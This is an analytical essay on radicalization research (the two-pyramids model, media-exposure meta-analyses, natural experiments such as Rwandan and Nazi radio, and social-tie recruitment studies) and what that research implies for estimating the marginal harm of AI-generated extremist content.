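# What radicalization research implies for estimates of harm from AI-generated extremist content

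## What radicalization and uplift mean, and the argument to be tested

Radicalization is the process by which people come to support violence for a political, religious or social cause and, in a few cases, to commit it. The word spread after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American security officials wanted to know what happens in a person's life before an attack, hoping to intervene earlier. Psychologists, criminologists and political scientists have since studied the question extensively, and much of their research concerns how much propaganda matters compared with friends, relatives and militant groups.

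Generative AI can produce extremist content quickly and at very little cost. Extremist content here means text, images, audio or video that promotes a violent extremist cause. An estimate of the resulting harm has to connect this content to violent acts. Many estimates do so by judging how convincing the content looks, although a good deal else has to happen before a piece of content leads to violence.

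### Opinion and action

Radicalization can mean two different outcomes. Cognitive radicalization means coming to support, justify or intend violence for a cause, while behavioral radicalization means taking part in such violence. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) make the best-known distinction between the two in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, where they draw a separate pyramid for each.

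The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about the cause at its base. Sympathizers, the next level up, believe in the cause but do not justify violence. Justifiers do, and the few people at the top feel a personal moral obligation to take up violence. The action pyramid starts with the inert, who do nothing. Activists work for the cause legally, radicals break the law for it, and terrorists, at the top, break the law in ways that target civilians. Everyone has a place on both pyramids, but can be at different levels on each. People can also skip levels on the way up or down.

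Earlier accounts treated radical belief and violence as stages of a single process. The psychologist Fathali Moghaddam's 2005 "staircase to terrorism", for example, placed joining a terrorist group one floor above justifying terrorism. McCauley and Moskalenko object that such accounts explain very little about the most important step, from belief to action, and they reject the popular image of a conveyor belt between the two. Some people join a violent group for revenge, for status, to escape their problems, or out of love for someone already inside, and may have no radical opinions when they do. Others hold radical opinions for years but lack the means or opportunity to act on them. Humam al-Balawi, who carried out a suicide bombing at a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan, had posted fierce jihadist material online for months but took no violent action until Jordanian intelligence sent him to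 Pakistan.

McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) present the most recent version of the model in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*. They keep both pyramids and call for more attention to what people believe the wider public thinks, because perceived approval can encourage violence and perceived disapproval can discourage it.

An often-quoted estimate that accompanies the model is that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review of 127 studies, repeats it as "less than 1%" who ever do. The figure comes from comparing a poll with a rough count, not from following a group of radicals over their lives. At least 5% of Muslims in the United States and the United Kingdom told pollsters that suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam is often or sometimes justified.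 McCauley and Moskalenko project this to about 50,000 adults and compare them with the "perhaps hundreds" who take part in jihadist violence. Five hundred out of 50,000 would be 1%, and two hundred would be 0.4%.

This calculation is rough because a poll answer is weak evidence of radical belief, some of the people who acted may never have held the belief, and a different cause or a stricter definition would give a different ratio. The order of magnitude is less sensitive to these problems. If the true number of actors were 5,000, nine in ten justifiers would still not have acted.

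Opinions are still relevant. Wolfowicz and colleagues think that cognitive radicalization probably underlies almost all terrorist acts, and they cite studies in which radical attitudes correlate with radical behavior. McCauley and Moskalenko put less weight on belief, but belief can have a real link to action even if few believers act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50,000 people in a population of a million adults justify violence and 200 of them act, while 10 of the other 950,000 do. A justifier is then nearly 400 times as likely to act as anyone else, but 99.6% of justifiers never act. Estimates of harm therefore cannot count changed minds as attacks. At a rate of 1%, a thousand new justifiers would mean ten attackers, and even that assumes that the newcomers resemble the people who already held the view.

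### Uplift and marginal harm

AI safety researchers use the term "uplift" for the increase in a harmful outcome when an AI model is available, compared with the same situation without it. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several definitions and finds that they conflict. The research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute means the help that bad actors get with harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI rarely uses the term, but has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another, with no human performance involved. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) likewise calls the notion "not well defined" and recommends deriving it from an explicit model of the risk, so that researchers know which outcome to measure.

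For extremism there are two such outcomes. Operational uplift is an increase in the ability to plan or carry out an attack. Motivational uplift is an increase in people's willingness to support or commit violence. Definitions based on human performance suit operational uplift, because a researcher can check whether a novice completes more steps of a laboratory task with a chatbot than without one. They suit motivational uplift less well, because coming to approve of violence isn't a task that a reader completes.

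In *AI Extremism*, a survey of possible misuses, Baele and Brace (2024) similarly distinguish between using generative models to create content and using them to get know-how. The match isn't exact, because creating content helps the propagandist, whereas motivational uplift, if there is any, occurs in the audience. A group that halves the time it needs to write a magazine benefits, but there is no motivational uplift unless someone who sees the magazine, or sees more of it, becomes more willing to support or commit violence than they would have been otherwise.

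"Without AI" does not mean without anything. In the usual uplift study, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) describes it, one group may use AI tools and the other has ordinary internet access. Scaled up from a study to a society, the same comparison gives marginal harm: the harm AI adds beyond what existing material and tools would have caused anyway. ("Marginal" here has the economist's sense of "additional". It does not mean "trivial".)

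The idea entered AI policy largely through the debate over open models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask how much such models raise the risk of misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, a model that lets non-experts make sexual images of a specific person creates a new risk, while one that supplies biological facts already on Wikipedia duplicates an existing one. The researchers checked seven published analyses of misuse against their framework and found six incomplete. They noted that those six were not necessarily wrong, but could not on their own show an increased risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later recommended that policymakers build their reasoning around this added, or marginal, risk.

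With propaganda, the comparison depends heavily on displacement, where AI content replaces human-made content that the same person would otherwise have seen. Someone who reads ten AI-written pamphlets instead of ten human-written ones has not been exposed to any more extremist content. Any marginal harm would have to come from the AI pamphlets being more effective.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls marginal reasoning a slippery slope. If developers compare each new model with the models already in circulation, every release seems to add only a little risk while the total climbs. The objection is serious and sound, but it applies to the choice of baseline. A fixed baseline of material and tools that don't depend on generative AI avoids the problem.

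### From output to violence

Between a model's output and an act of violence there are six links:

1. Production: someone uses a model to make extremist content.
2. Distribution: the content reaches a website, channel, feed or conversation.
3. Exposure: a person sees it.
4. Attitude change: that person becomes more supportive of violence for the cause, or starts to justify it.
5. Intention: the person means to take part.
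6. Act: the person takes part.

Attitude change and intention together make up cognitive radicalization, and the act is behavioral radicalization. People drop out at every link, so strong evidence about one link is only weak evidence about the next. Later links have also been studied less. Wolfowicz and colleagues could analyze 101 risk and protective factors for radical attitudes, 45 for radical intentions and 33 for radical behavior. The chain also covers only radicalization through content. Someone who follows a brother into a militant cell may never have seen extremist content or changed their attitudes.

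An early study of AI and extremism shows how easily a finding about what a model can write can turn into a claim about violence. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, short prompts in the style of extremist forum threads, manifestos and conspiracy theories. To avoid cherry-picking, they printed only results from the first or second attempt. After seeing a handful of examples, GPT-3 could write consistently in an ideology's voice across several formats. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had needed hours of extra training on a collection of manifestos, after which everything it wrote sounded like a manifesto.

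So far this is a good finding about production. McGuffie and Newhouse then evaluated GPT-3's writing using four features of influential content drawn from the radicalization literature. Such content tends to build a strong group identity, give the impression of a large and active movement, encourage anonymous participation, and repeat its narratives consistently. The next section of their paper is titled "Output Reveals Radicalization Efficacy".

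McGuffie and Newhouse had only prompts and outputs. No readers took part in the study, so it could not measure efficacy, which is an effect on people. The text under that heading is more careful, since they write only of what synthetic forums "could" do. Elsewhere they grant that radicalization and recruitment generally happen through social interaction, and in their conclusion they propose a survey to measure the "believability and efficacy" of synthetic content, although they had already claimed efficacy in the heading. But in their executive summary, which reaches more people than the caveats do, they call successful weaponization "likely" in the absence of safeguards.

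Baele and Brace later cited the study for its finding that prompts could get a GPT model to produce extremist prose. Inkstick's *AI Will Make Extremists More Effective Too* also cited this finding, but its title is about effectiveness.

A follow-up had the same gap between what was measured and what was concluded. CREST's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a guide from a British security research center, reports a survey of academics who had published on the language of the Islamic State (ISIS). When they did not know that AI had written some of the paragraphs, they attributed the fake ISIS paragraphs to ISIS 87% of the time, one percentage point more often than the genuine ones. The imitation was impressive, but mistaking a paragraph for the work of ISIS does not move an expert any closer to ISIS, so the guide's description of the threat as "evident" goes beyond what the survey measured.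 GPT-3 is now outdated, and whether models can write such text is no longer in doubt. Developers' current output tests still measure production, scoring what a model writes or refuses to write.

### Reading r and g

Researchers usually report what happens to people after exposure as one of two numbers. The first, r, is a correlation, which measures how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Suppose that 100 people have watched extremist videos and 100 have not, and that half of the 200 express some support for violence. If r is 0.10, then 55 of the viewers and 45 of the non-viewers express support. Wolfowicz and colleagues call values from 0.30 to 0.49 moderate and values from 0.50 to 0.63 large, and most of the factors in their review fall below 0.30.

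A correlation alone cannot show that the videos changed anybody. The ten extra supporters might result from an exposure effect, the change in a person caused by seeing extremist content. They might equally result from selection, the tendency of people who already hold extreme views to seek out extreme content and company.

Experiments get around selection by deciding at random who sees what, and they often report the second number, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two group averages, divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

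g ≈ (average of the exposed group − average of the unexposed group) ÷ pooled standard deviation

A correction factor, close to 1 except in very small studies, keeps small samples from exaggerating the result. Suppose researchers measure support for violence on a scale from 0 to 100, and scores have a standard deviation of 20. If people who read a pamphlet average 34 and people who read something neutral average 30, g is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2. With bell-shaped scores, the average pamphlet reader would score higher than about 58% of the comparison group. For two groups of equal size, a g of 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.10, so the same effect looks twice as big in g as in r.

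Neither r nor g is a rate of violence, and if the scale measures attitudes, even a large value is evidence only of attitude change.

### The argument

A case for expecting little harm from AI-generated extremist content rests on four premises.

- Premise 1: exposure to extremist content, by itself, changes few people.
- Premise 2: recruitment into violence runs mainly through social ties.
- Premise 3: extremist material is already abundant.
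- Premise 4: AI output works on people in the way that existing material does.
- Conclusion: AI's marginal harm is small.

The first two premises concern what happens to people after exposure. If both are true, content alone seldom leads anyone to act. Premise 3 concerns supply. Where people can already find more propaganda than they could ever read, new material mostly displaces what they would have seen anyway. To some extent, the argument can hold even if one of these premises is wrong. If exposure changed more people than Premise 1 implies, abundance could still keep AI's added effect small. If material were scarcer than Premise 3 implies, the weak effects of exposure would still limit the harm.

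Premise 4 has no such backup. Nearly all the research behind the other three premises deals with videos, magazines, forums and speeches that people made, so applying it to AI depends on Premise 4. Premise 4 is also the most vulnerable to changes in the technology. A chatbot that talks with someone every day for months may be more like a friend than a pamphlet, in which case Premise 2 would count against the conclusion.

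The words "few" and "small" can also mislead. A tiny share of a very large audience can still be many people, and an increase that is small relative to existing extremist violence can still do serious harm to its victims. The argument also does not cover operational uplift, because all four premises could be true of a model that also made attacks easier to plan.

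## How much extremist material changes the people who see it

Premise 1 is that exposure to extremist content, by itself, changes few people. The ideal test would show such content to a random half of a large group, keep it from the other half, and follow everyone for years. Researchers can't run this test because it would be unethical to show people material expected to radicalize them. Instead, they have relied on short experiments with milder material, on surveys, and on a few cases in which geography or technology happened to bring hateful media to some places and not others.

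Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022) reviewed the experiments and surveys in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes*. They kept 53 studies from nearly 48,000 search results, 4 of them experimental and 49 observational. They excluded much of the research on online extremism because it analyzed content, platforms or groups rather than effects on individuals. Each study also had to measure support for political violence, willingness to use it, or participation in it, so a study of votes for a populist party did not qualify. They rated most of the 53 studies as low in quality.

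### The experiments

Across 12 samples with 3,196 people, exposure raised support for violence by g = 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.19. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, that is a difference of 1.6 points. Because the interval includes zero, the experiments are compatible with no effect, but not with a large average effect, at least for the sort of material they used.

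Most of the participants saw nothing extremist, however. Azeem and colleagues gave 322 people in the United States and Pakistan positive or negative news stories about political events. Jones and Paris ran six experiments with 1,333 Americans to study dystopian fiction. They showed some participants highlights from action films and others footage of a political protest, and compared each group with a control group. Kalmoe's three experiments used political messages in violent or neutral language. All of these experiments measured whether people came to justify political violence, but none tested propaganda from a violent group.

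*Is Extreme in the Eye of the Beholder* (Shortland, Nader and colleagues, 2020) tested how an extremist video affects the people who see it. The researchers recruited 1,112 Americans aged 18 to 26, an age group they considered at greater risk. More than four in five were men. Everyone first answered questionnaires about their empathy, aggression and hostility, and was then randomly assigned to one of eight groups. One group saw no video, another watched a six-minute ISIS film in which a known fighter talks about attacks in Canada, and the other six saw the same film with a message against extremism before or after it.

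Afterwards everyone rated their agreement with the 24 statements in the Militant Extremist Mindset questionnaire. Ten are about whether violence is justified, six about whether the world is vile, and eight about belief in God and heaven. The questionnaire is an odd choice for this purpose because 14 of its statements are not about violence. Christian participants scored higher than non-religious ones, as expected on a scale that counts belief in heaven toward extremism. A film that changed only people's views of violence would have changed the total score less than it changed those views.

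The film had no consistent effect. In the simplest analysis, people who saw it without a counter-message scored lower on the extremist mindset than people who saw nothing, but this difference disappeared when the researchers removed one unusual participant. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people who had seen extremist propaganda completed an ambiguous story less aggressively than people who had not. Perhaps propaganda repels many of the people who see it. Shortland and colleagues caution that their film may have been too weak to have an effect, since they could not ethically show violence against people.

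The experiment was also fairly small for this question. Only two of its eight groups, about 280 people in total, saw either the film alone or nothing. A comparison of that size has a margin of error of roughly 0.24 on g, so it could easily miss an effect of 0.1 or even 0.2. Those 280 people make up less than a tenth of the 3,196 in the pooled estimate, and they are the only ones who took part in a test of real extremist content.

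The review by Wolfowicz and colleagues also gives a higher figure. The eight samples whose original papers reported plain group averages gave g = 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29), while the four with only regression results gave −0.10. Wolfowicz and colleagues conclude that 0.08 is probably an underestimate. But leaving out those four samples, three from Kalmoe and one from Shortland, also removes the only real propaganda. The remaining samples used slanted news, film highlights and protest footage, and it is hard to see why those should give a better estimate for extremist content.

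For people high in trait aggression (a lasting tendency toward anger and attack), the pooled effect was 0.13 (0.01 to 0.25). It rises to 0.18 without the ISIS film, so the evidence that aggressive people are more susceptible comes from Kalmoe's political messages. In Shortland and colleagues' experiment, aggressive participants scored higher on the extremist mindset whether or not they had seen the film. The researchers did not find that the film affected aggressive people more than others, so this result does not support their hypothesis that aggression changes the effect of exposure, although they count it as support.

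An average can also hide a few large changes. Suppose a video does nothing to 95% of viewers and moves the other 5% by a dramatic 1.6 standard deviations. The average shift is then 0.08 standard deviations, the same as if every viewer had moved by 0.08. Premise 1 would be true in the first case, since few people changed, but those few might be the ones who matter. Working out what a shift of 0.08 would mean for an outcome as rare as terrorism requires a separate calculation.

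### Larger numbers from surveys

The associations in surveys are larger than the effects in experiments. People who reported coming across radical content online were more likely to support or intend violence (r = 0.24), and so were people who had actively looked for it (r = 0.22). The correlations with taking part in violence were 0.23 for coming across the content and 0.28 for seeking it out. An experimental effect of g = 0.08 is equivalent to about r = 0.04, so the survey correlations are five to seven times as large.

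General media use was barely correlated with cognitive radicalization: 0.01 for watching television, 0.02 for using Facebook and 0.05 for time spent online. The correlation was 0.28 for passive exposure to radical content, but only 0.10 for content that was merely violent. Among the kinds of material people actively sought, information about radical groups had the strongest association with radical views (0.31). The ISIS magazine *Dabiq* and al-Qaeda's *Inspire* were both a little under 0.3, and beheading videos were lowest at 0.16. One plausible explanation is that beheading videos attract many people who are curious or want to be shocked, while reading up on a group takes some interest in its cause.

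The figures for violence are the hardest to reconcile with Premise 1. Risk factors usually correlate more weakly with behavior than with attitudes, but exposure to radical content correlated about equally with both. Its correlation with radical behavior was close to that of low self-control (0.28) and not far below that of having deviant peers (0.30). Wolfowicz and colleagues suggest that such content may help lead people who already hold radical views to act on them.

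The evidence for this is thin, though. Of the four estimates behind the 0.23 correlation for passive exposure, two measured social media use in general. The two that measured exposure to radical content gave 0.17. The correlation was also lower in studies that compared actual terrorists with other people (0.13) than in those where people reported their own violence (0.32), although the difference could be due to chance. Self-reported political violence can include acts far less serious than terrorism, and people who admit to it may also be more willing to admit what they read.

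### Influence, selection and common causes

The correlations are much larger than the experimental effect, perhaps partly because influence builds up over many exposures, which a short experiment would miss. But a correlation also reflects selection (people who already support violence may seek out extremist content) and any factor that makes people more likely both to see such content and to support violence.

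Low self-control is one such common cause. It is among the better-established risk factors for radicalization, and it also predicts exposure to radical content, possibly because impulsive people spend more time online and are less careful about what they open. In an invented population of 1,000 people, 200 have low self-control. Of those 200, half see extremist content and a fifth justify violence. Of the other 800, a tenth see it and a twentieth justify violence. If the content has no effect, about 13% of those who saw it will still justify violence, compared with 7% of those who did not, which gives a correlation of about 0.09 between exposure and justifying violence. A survey can therefore find a respectable correlation that comes entirely from differences between people.

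The studies in the review could do little to rule this out. Wolfowicz and colleagues used simple correlations where they could, because the original studies adjusted for different things and their adjusted results were hard to compare. For general media use, there were enough studies to compare the two kinds of estimate. Simple correlations averaged 0.11, while estimates adjusted for other factors averaged zero. The two averages came from different studies, so adjustment may not account for the whole gap, and nobody could make the same comparison for radical content. In research on media and aggression, some studies also found that adjustment cuts the correlation by half.

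Memory may inflate the figures too. The surveys asked people what they had seen, and someone who cares about a cause is more likely to remember a video about it.

Nearly all the surveys questioned people only once, which makes it harder to separate selection from influence. Researchers who compare convicted terrorists with other people know that the exposure came before the crime, but not whether it came before the beliefs. Other research has found that people's radical and violent beliefs predict whether they later engage with radical content. Wolfowicz and colleagues say that they cannot determine the direction of cause from their data, and that radicalization may be as likely to lead to exposure as the reverse.

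Only two studies in the review followed people over time. One followed Israeli and Palestinian young people who had seen political violence in the media. Wolfowicz and colleagues report that exposure had no relationship with later radical attitudes once the researchers controlled for earlier exposure and beliefs, but this summary oversimplifies the results a little. Young people who had seen more violence later expressed stronger support for war, and exposure hardened their existing views about aggression toward the other side. The study is therefore better evidence that exposure reinforces people's views than that it converts them. Most of what these young people had seen was also presumably coverage of a conflict around them rather than recruitment propaganda.

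In the other study, of 216 young people in Hong Kong, online political and radical activity did predict later radical behavior, even after the researchers accounted for earlier activity and behavior. But posting and organizing online are already forms of participation, so this is weak evidence about how watching or reading alone affects people.

Influence and selection can also reinforce each other. A person with a grievance looks for material that confirms it, becomes a bit more convinced, and then looks for more. Media researchers call this a reinforcing spiral. If this is the usual pattern, the correlation can't be cleanly divided between selection and influence, because what people choose to view depends partly on how earlier material influenced them. But the pattern would limit the risk to people who already have a grievance.

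### Do recommendation systems supply the audience?

The selection objection would be weaker if platforms regularly pushed extremist content on people who had shown no interest in it. Studies of what people watched on YouTube mostly did not find this pattern, although many commentators in the late 2010s believed that the site recommended ever more extreme videos to ordinary viewers.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues, in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), used browsing records from more than 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019. They found no sign that recommendations were systematically driving people to far-right videos, and concluded that viewers' own preferences explained much of the viewing. Chen and colleagues reached a similar result in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), which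 combined browsing data from 1,181 Americans in 2020 with surveys of their opinions. A small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist channels, and they often subscribed to these channels or followed links from other websites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for such videos and rarely clicked on them.

These findings don't rule out harm from recommendation systems. YouTube did recommend extremist videos to subscribers, which could deepen their existing commitment. The data are also several years old and come from one platform, and viewers have less choice when a feed selects each video automatically. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Trends in exposure to fringe and radical content and groups online* reports a more recent survey of 9,951 Australians, conducted in late 2024. Algorithmic suggestions played a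 larger part in both first and repeated exposure than they had in 2022. Fewer respondents reported seeing or seeking out fringe or radical content, but respondents were much more likely to have seen content that called for violence.

The survey relies on people's own accounts of how they found the material, and most people are not very good at working out afterwards why a video appeared on their screen. It also did not measure whether the content changed anyone. Still, if accidental exposure is becoming more common, the YouTube studies will become a less reliable guide to who sees this material.

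### A few minutes and several months

The experiments avoid the surveys' selection problem by assigning exposure at random, but they test much less exposure than a committed follower of an extremist movement may get. A follower may spend months reading the movement's magazines, watching its videos and talking with other followers, while a participant in an experiment watches a stranger's video for six minutes. Social learning theories hold that people pick up attitudes toward violence much as they pick up other attitudes, and that the frequency, duration and intensity of contact all matter, and the experiments provide very little of any of these.

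*Far-Right Online Radicalization*, a literature review, rejects the idea that the internet causes people to adopt far-right beliefs, but accepts that some features of online platforms may help them do so gradually. An experiment that ends within an hour could miss such gradual change completely. Its participants also don't choose the video, watch it without friends or forum members who might praise it, and see only material mild enough for an ethics committee to approve. These conditions probably make the laboratory effect smaller than the effect of real immersion on a receptive person.

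How much smaller is unknown. If every exposure added 0.08 and nothing faded, ten videos would produce a shift of 0.8, which is very large. But a shift measured immediately after a video may fade by the next morning, and a tenth video with the same message probably adds less than the first. None of the four experiments exposed people repeatedly or measured their attitudes again later, so multiplying the effect by the number of videos is no better justified than assuming that it disappears overnight.

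Researchers have been slow to fill this gap. In 2019, *Reviewing the Role of the Internet in Radicalization Processes* said that researchers had not sufficiently studied either the users of extremist sites or how the sites might affect them. Rothut and colleagues (2026), in *Radicalization and the internet*, surveyed 25 years of research and counted 382 publications, half of them from 2021 or later. Only 34 were longitudinal, and fewer than half defined radicalization.

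Rothut and colleagues conclude that short-term exposure rarely radicalizes anyone on its own, and they describe the internet as a catalyst, not a root cause. The effect of exposure depends on what people already believe, how strongly they identify with a group, and traits such as authoritarianism, aggression and a need to feel significant. These findings fit the 2022 review well but don't independently confirm its numbers, because the two reviews draw on much of the same literature. A scoping review like this one also maps what researchers have studied and found without pooling the results into a new estimate.

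Online extremist material can matter even if it is a catalyst for radicalization rather than the root cause, because a catalyst can speed up a process considerably. For example, someone who would have become violent after five years without the material might do so after one year with it. Rothut and colleagues report some evidence that radicalization now takes less time than it used to.

### Radio, Facebook and violence across whole populations

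The strongest evidence against Premise 1 comes from natural experiments, in which something unrelated to people's opinions, such as a hill that blocks a radio signal, determines who receives a message. Researchers can then compare places that received the message with similar places that did not. Selection is much less of a problem in these studies, and researchers can measure actual violence.

The best-known case is Rwanda, where the station RTLM encouraged violence against the Tutsi minority before and during the genocide of 1994. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with good and poor reception, using differences caused by the country's hilly terrain. He measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted for genocide crimes. Villages with better reception had more participants, and he attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10%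 of the total, to the broadcasts. Most of the effect on organized militia violence was indirect, with broadcasts in one village increasing participation in neighboring ones. Radio seems to have worked partly by prompting people to recruit others, which makes the effects of content and social ties hard to treat as strictly separate.

Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of participation, and people with good reception were not necessarily listening. Scott Straus had earlier raised a broader objection in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), based partly on interviews with convicted perpetrators. He argued that radio could not account for the start of most of the violence or for most people's participation, and that face-to-face mobilization mattered more. In his account, radio had a marginal effect, spurring on a small number of people and reinforcing what others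 were hearing in person. This is closer to Yanagizawa-Drott's result than it first appears, because an estimate that radio accounted for 10% of participation leaves 90% to other causes.

A perpetrator's denial that the radio influenced him is also weak evidence, because people commonly believe that the media has little influence on them but a considerable influence on everyone else. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite interviews with dozens of imprisoned terrorism offenders who believed this.

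Germany between the wars is a second case, and an unusually useful one because the political direction of radio broadcasts changed. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena and colleagues (2015) compared areas with stronger and weaker radio signals. While the democratic government controlled political news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could receive the radio. After Hitler became chancellor and the Nazis took over the broadcasts, the effect reversed. Later, radio propaganda increased antisemitic acts and denunciations of Jews to the authorities.

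The propaganda was most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where antisemitism had historically been low, as one would expect if propaganda mainly strengthens existing hostility. As in Rwanda, the comparison is between places rather than individual listeners, so it relies on areas with strong and weak signals being otherwise alike. It also cannot show whether the broadcasts persuaded listeners or simply made clear to all of them that the state now approved of attacks on Jews.

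The most recent of the three cases involves social media. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany. When anti-refugee posts became more common on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany, attacks increased more in towns with heavier social media use than in otherwise similar towns. This link largely disappeared during major outages of Facebook or the local internet, which is difficult to explain if the posts and the attacks were both simply responses to the same news.

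Critics have focused on the measurements. Müller and Schwarz had no direct count of Facebook users in each town, so they estimated local use from the followers of particular pages. Major outages are also rare, so much of the result depends on a few weeks. The study also does not show whether the attackers had read the posts themselves, heard about them from friends, or sensed that their neighbors were getting angrier.

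The three cases are strong evidence that media can cause violence, but they differ in important ways from one person reading propaganda alone. RTLM's listeners lived among militias that were already organizing murder, under authorities who encouraged it, and Nazi listeners could attack Jews with little fear of punishment. A broadcast also reaches everybody at once, so listeners learn both what the station is urging and that their neighbors have heard it too. Someone reading a magazine alone in Ohio gets no sign that the neighbors have read it, and has no such militia nearby to join.

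The attacks on refugees in Germany are the hardest case to set aside because no state was behind them. Even there, the posts circulated within communities during a period of intense public hostility to refugees. Much of the material was hostile to refugees but did not openly promote violence, so it would often fall outside the definition of extremist content. An estimate that covers only manifestos and recruitment videos could therefore miss some of the content most likely to lead to violence.

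Premise 1 therefore depends mostly on the phrase "by itself." The experiments and surveys give little reason to think that extremist content converts many people who have no prior sympathy for the cause and no contact with its supporters. But the natural experiments show that hateful media can add substantially to violence where hostility is already widespread and other people are ready to act. So a large amount of AI-generated material would be more worrying in a town where mobs are already gathering than among the same number of scattered readers.

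## How much friends, family and groups drive recruitment

Premise 2, that people are recruited into violence mainly through social ties, draws heavily on the work of Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer who began collecting biographies of jihadists after the 11 September attacks. *The Global Salafi Jihad* (2003), his testimony to the US commission on those attacks, described more than 130 members of al-Qaeda and allied groups. Existing friendships played an important role in joining in 65% of cases, and another 15% joined through relatives. The Indonesians in the sample had all studied under one cleric, Abu Bakar Baasyir. Only about 10% gave religious belief as their sole reason for joining.

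Three-quarters of the people Sageman studied had joined while living abroad. Typically, homesick young men met at a mosque, moved into an apartment together and gradually took on the beliefs of the most extreme among them. Sageman found no dedicated recruiters and no aggressive publicity campaign to attract new members.

Sageman extended this work to 172 people in a 2004 book. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the book, *Understanding Terror Networks*, says that tight bonds of family and friendship helped the movement survive, but notes that Sageman still held the men fully responsible for choosing violence. Sageman admitted that the book lacks a relevant control group, which is a serious weakness. The CIA's *Review: Understanding Terror Networks* says this would normally have made the reviewer stop reading, but that the reviewer was glad to have continued.

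The missing comparison matters because people join all sorts of things through friends, and many homesick students share apartments with friends from the mosque without joining anything violent. Sageman's percentages describe how members joined, so we can't use them to work out how much having such friends raised anyone's chance of joining.

### The argument about the internet

By 2008 Sageman thought these groups were forming online. In a second book, *Leaderless Jihad*, he argued that online radicalization had replaced the face-to-face kind from about 2004. Government Executive's *Analyst warns of third Islamic terrorist wave, enabled by Internet* (2008) reported a talk in which he described a new generation, mostly young Muslims in Europe, whose anger grew in chat rooms and forums that worked as "echo chambers".

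Sageman thought that the images on jihadist websites only reinforced the views of people who had already made up their minds, and that conversation was what had changed things. He still believed in the importance of social ties, but thought they had moved online.

Bruce Hoffman, a historian of terrorism, replied in *Foreign Affairs* that al-Qaeda's central organization was alive and well. According to the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, the two disagreed about where radicalization happens. Hoffman placed it in a core of leaders who oversaw recruitment and training, often overseas, while Sageman placed it in loose local groups in Europe and America. Sageman defended his view in *The old Al Qaeda has faded* (2008), calling bin Laden's original organization a fading force.

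The dispute had large consequences for counterterrorism but smaller ones for Premise 2, because recruits in both accounts depend on other people, whether trainers in a camp or friends in a forum.

David Tucker's *Jihad Dramatically Transformed?* (2010) disputes Sageman's evidence for his claim about the internet. In two of Sageman's six cases, the Madrid and Cairo bombings, the internet supplied only a document or instructions, not interaction. The plotters in the other four communicated online but also met in person, and only those in a German plot had met online first. Sageman also cited a review article for the claim that feelings are stronger online than offline by almost every measure. Tucker checked the article and found a much narrower result, that in two experiments people who first met online liked each other more than people who first met in person.

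Tucker's best evidence comes from records captured in Iraq, which covered 177 foreign fighters from the Middle East and North Africa. 84% had met their recruitment coordinator through a social connection, 6% through family and 6% through a religious connection. Only 3.4% mentioned the internet. But a man who had watched insurgent videos for a year and then asked his cousin for an introduction would count under family. The records are therefore good evidence of how people gained access to the insurgency, but not of why they wanted to join. They also come from a time and region in which far fewer people were online than today.

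### Who travels and who stays

*Choosing Where to Fight*, by Jensen, Ferguson and colleagues, summarizes several later studies that mapped whole networks of foreign fighters. Nearly 80% of 99 Germans who joined ISIS had mobilized within a single interconnected network. Among Australian ISIS fighters, 81% had a connection to at least one other foreign fighter, compared with 46% among Canadians.

All of those studies looked only at people who went. Jensen and colleagues added a comparison group, but it consisted of other extremists rather than ordinary people. Of the 224 Americans in their study who acted for ISIS between 2013 and 2020, 135 had tried to travel to join it and 89 had plotted attacks at home. They recorded who had a "trusted" tie, meaning an extremist relative, romantic partner or friend from before either of them radicalized. Among the would-be travelers, 48.1% had one, compared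 with 13.5% of the home plotters.

Of the people with a trusted tie, 84% tried to travel, compared with 48% of those without one. After adjusting for age, immigrant background and a few other factors, the odds of being a traveler were 5.6 times as high for people with a trusted tie, though odds exaggerate the difference if read as probabilities. In Minneapolis, a network of 38 people included one man who helped 11 others with their travel plans and a set of brothers who brought in three cousins.

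Jensen and colleagues argue that most of these people would have preferred to fight abroad and that those without contacts settled for an attack at home. They concede that they could not confirm this preference for everyone. Someone who always meant to attack at home would have had less reason to look for other extremists, so their lack of contacts could be a result of the plan rather than its cause.

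The study also found that 100 of the 224 people had no known connection to any other extremist in the United States, online or offline, which is hard to reconcile with Premise 2. Those who plotted at home averaged fewer than one such connection. Ties seem to have had a lot to do with where these people tried to fight, but the study can't show that ties made them willing to fight, and many became willing without any known extremist friends in the country.

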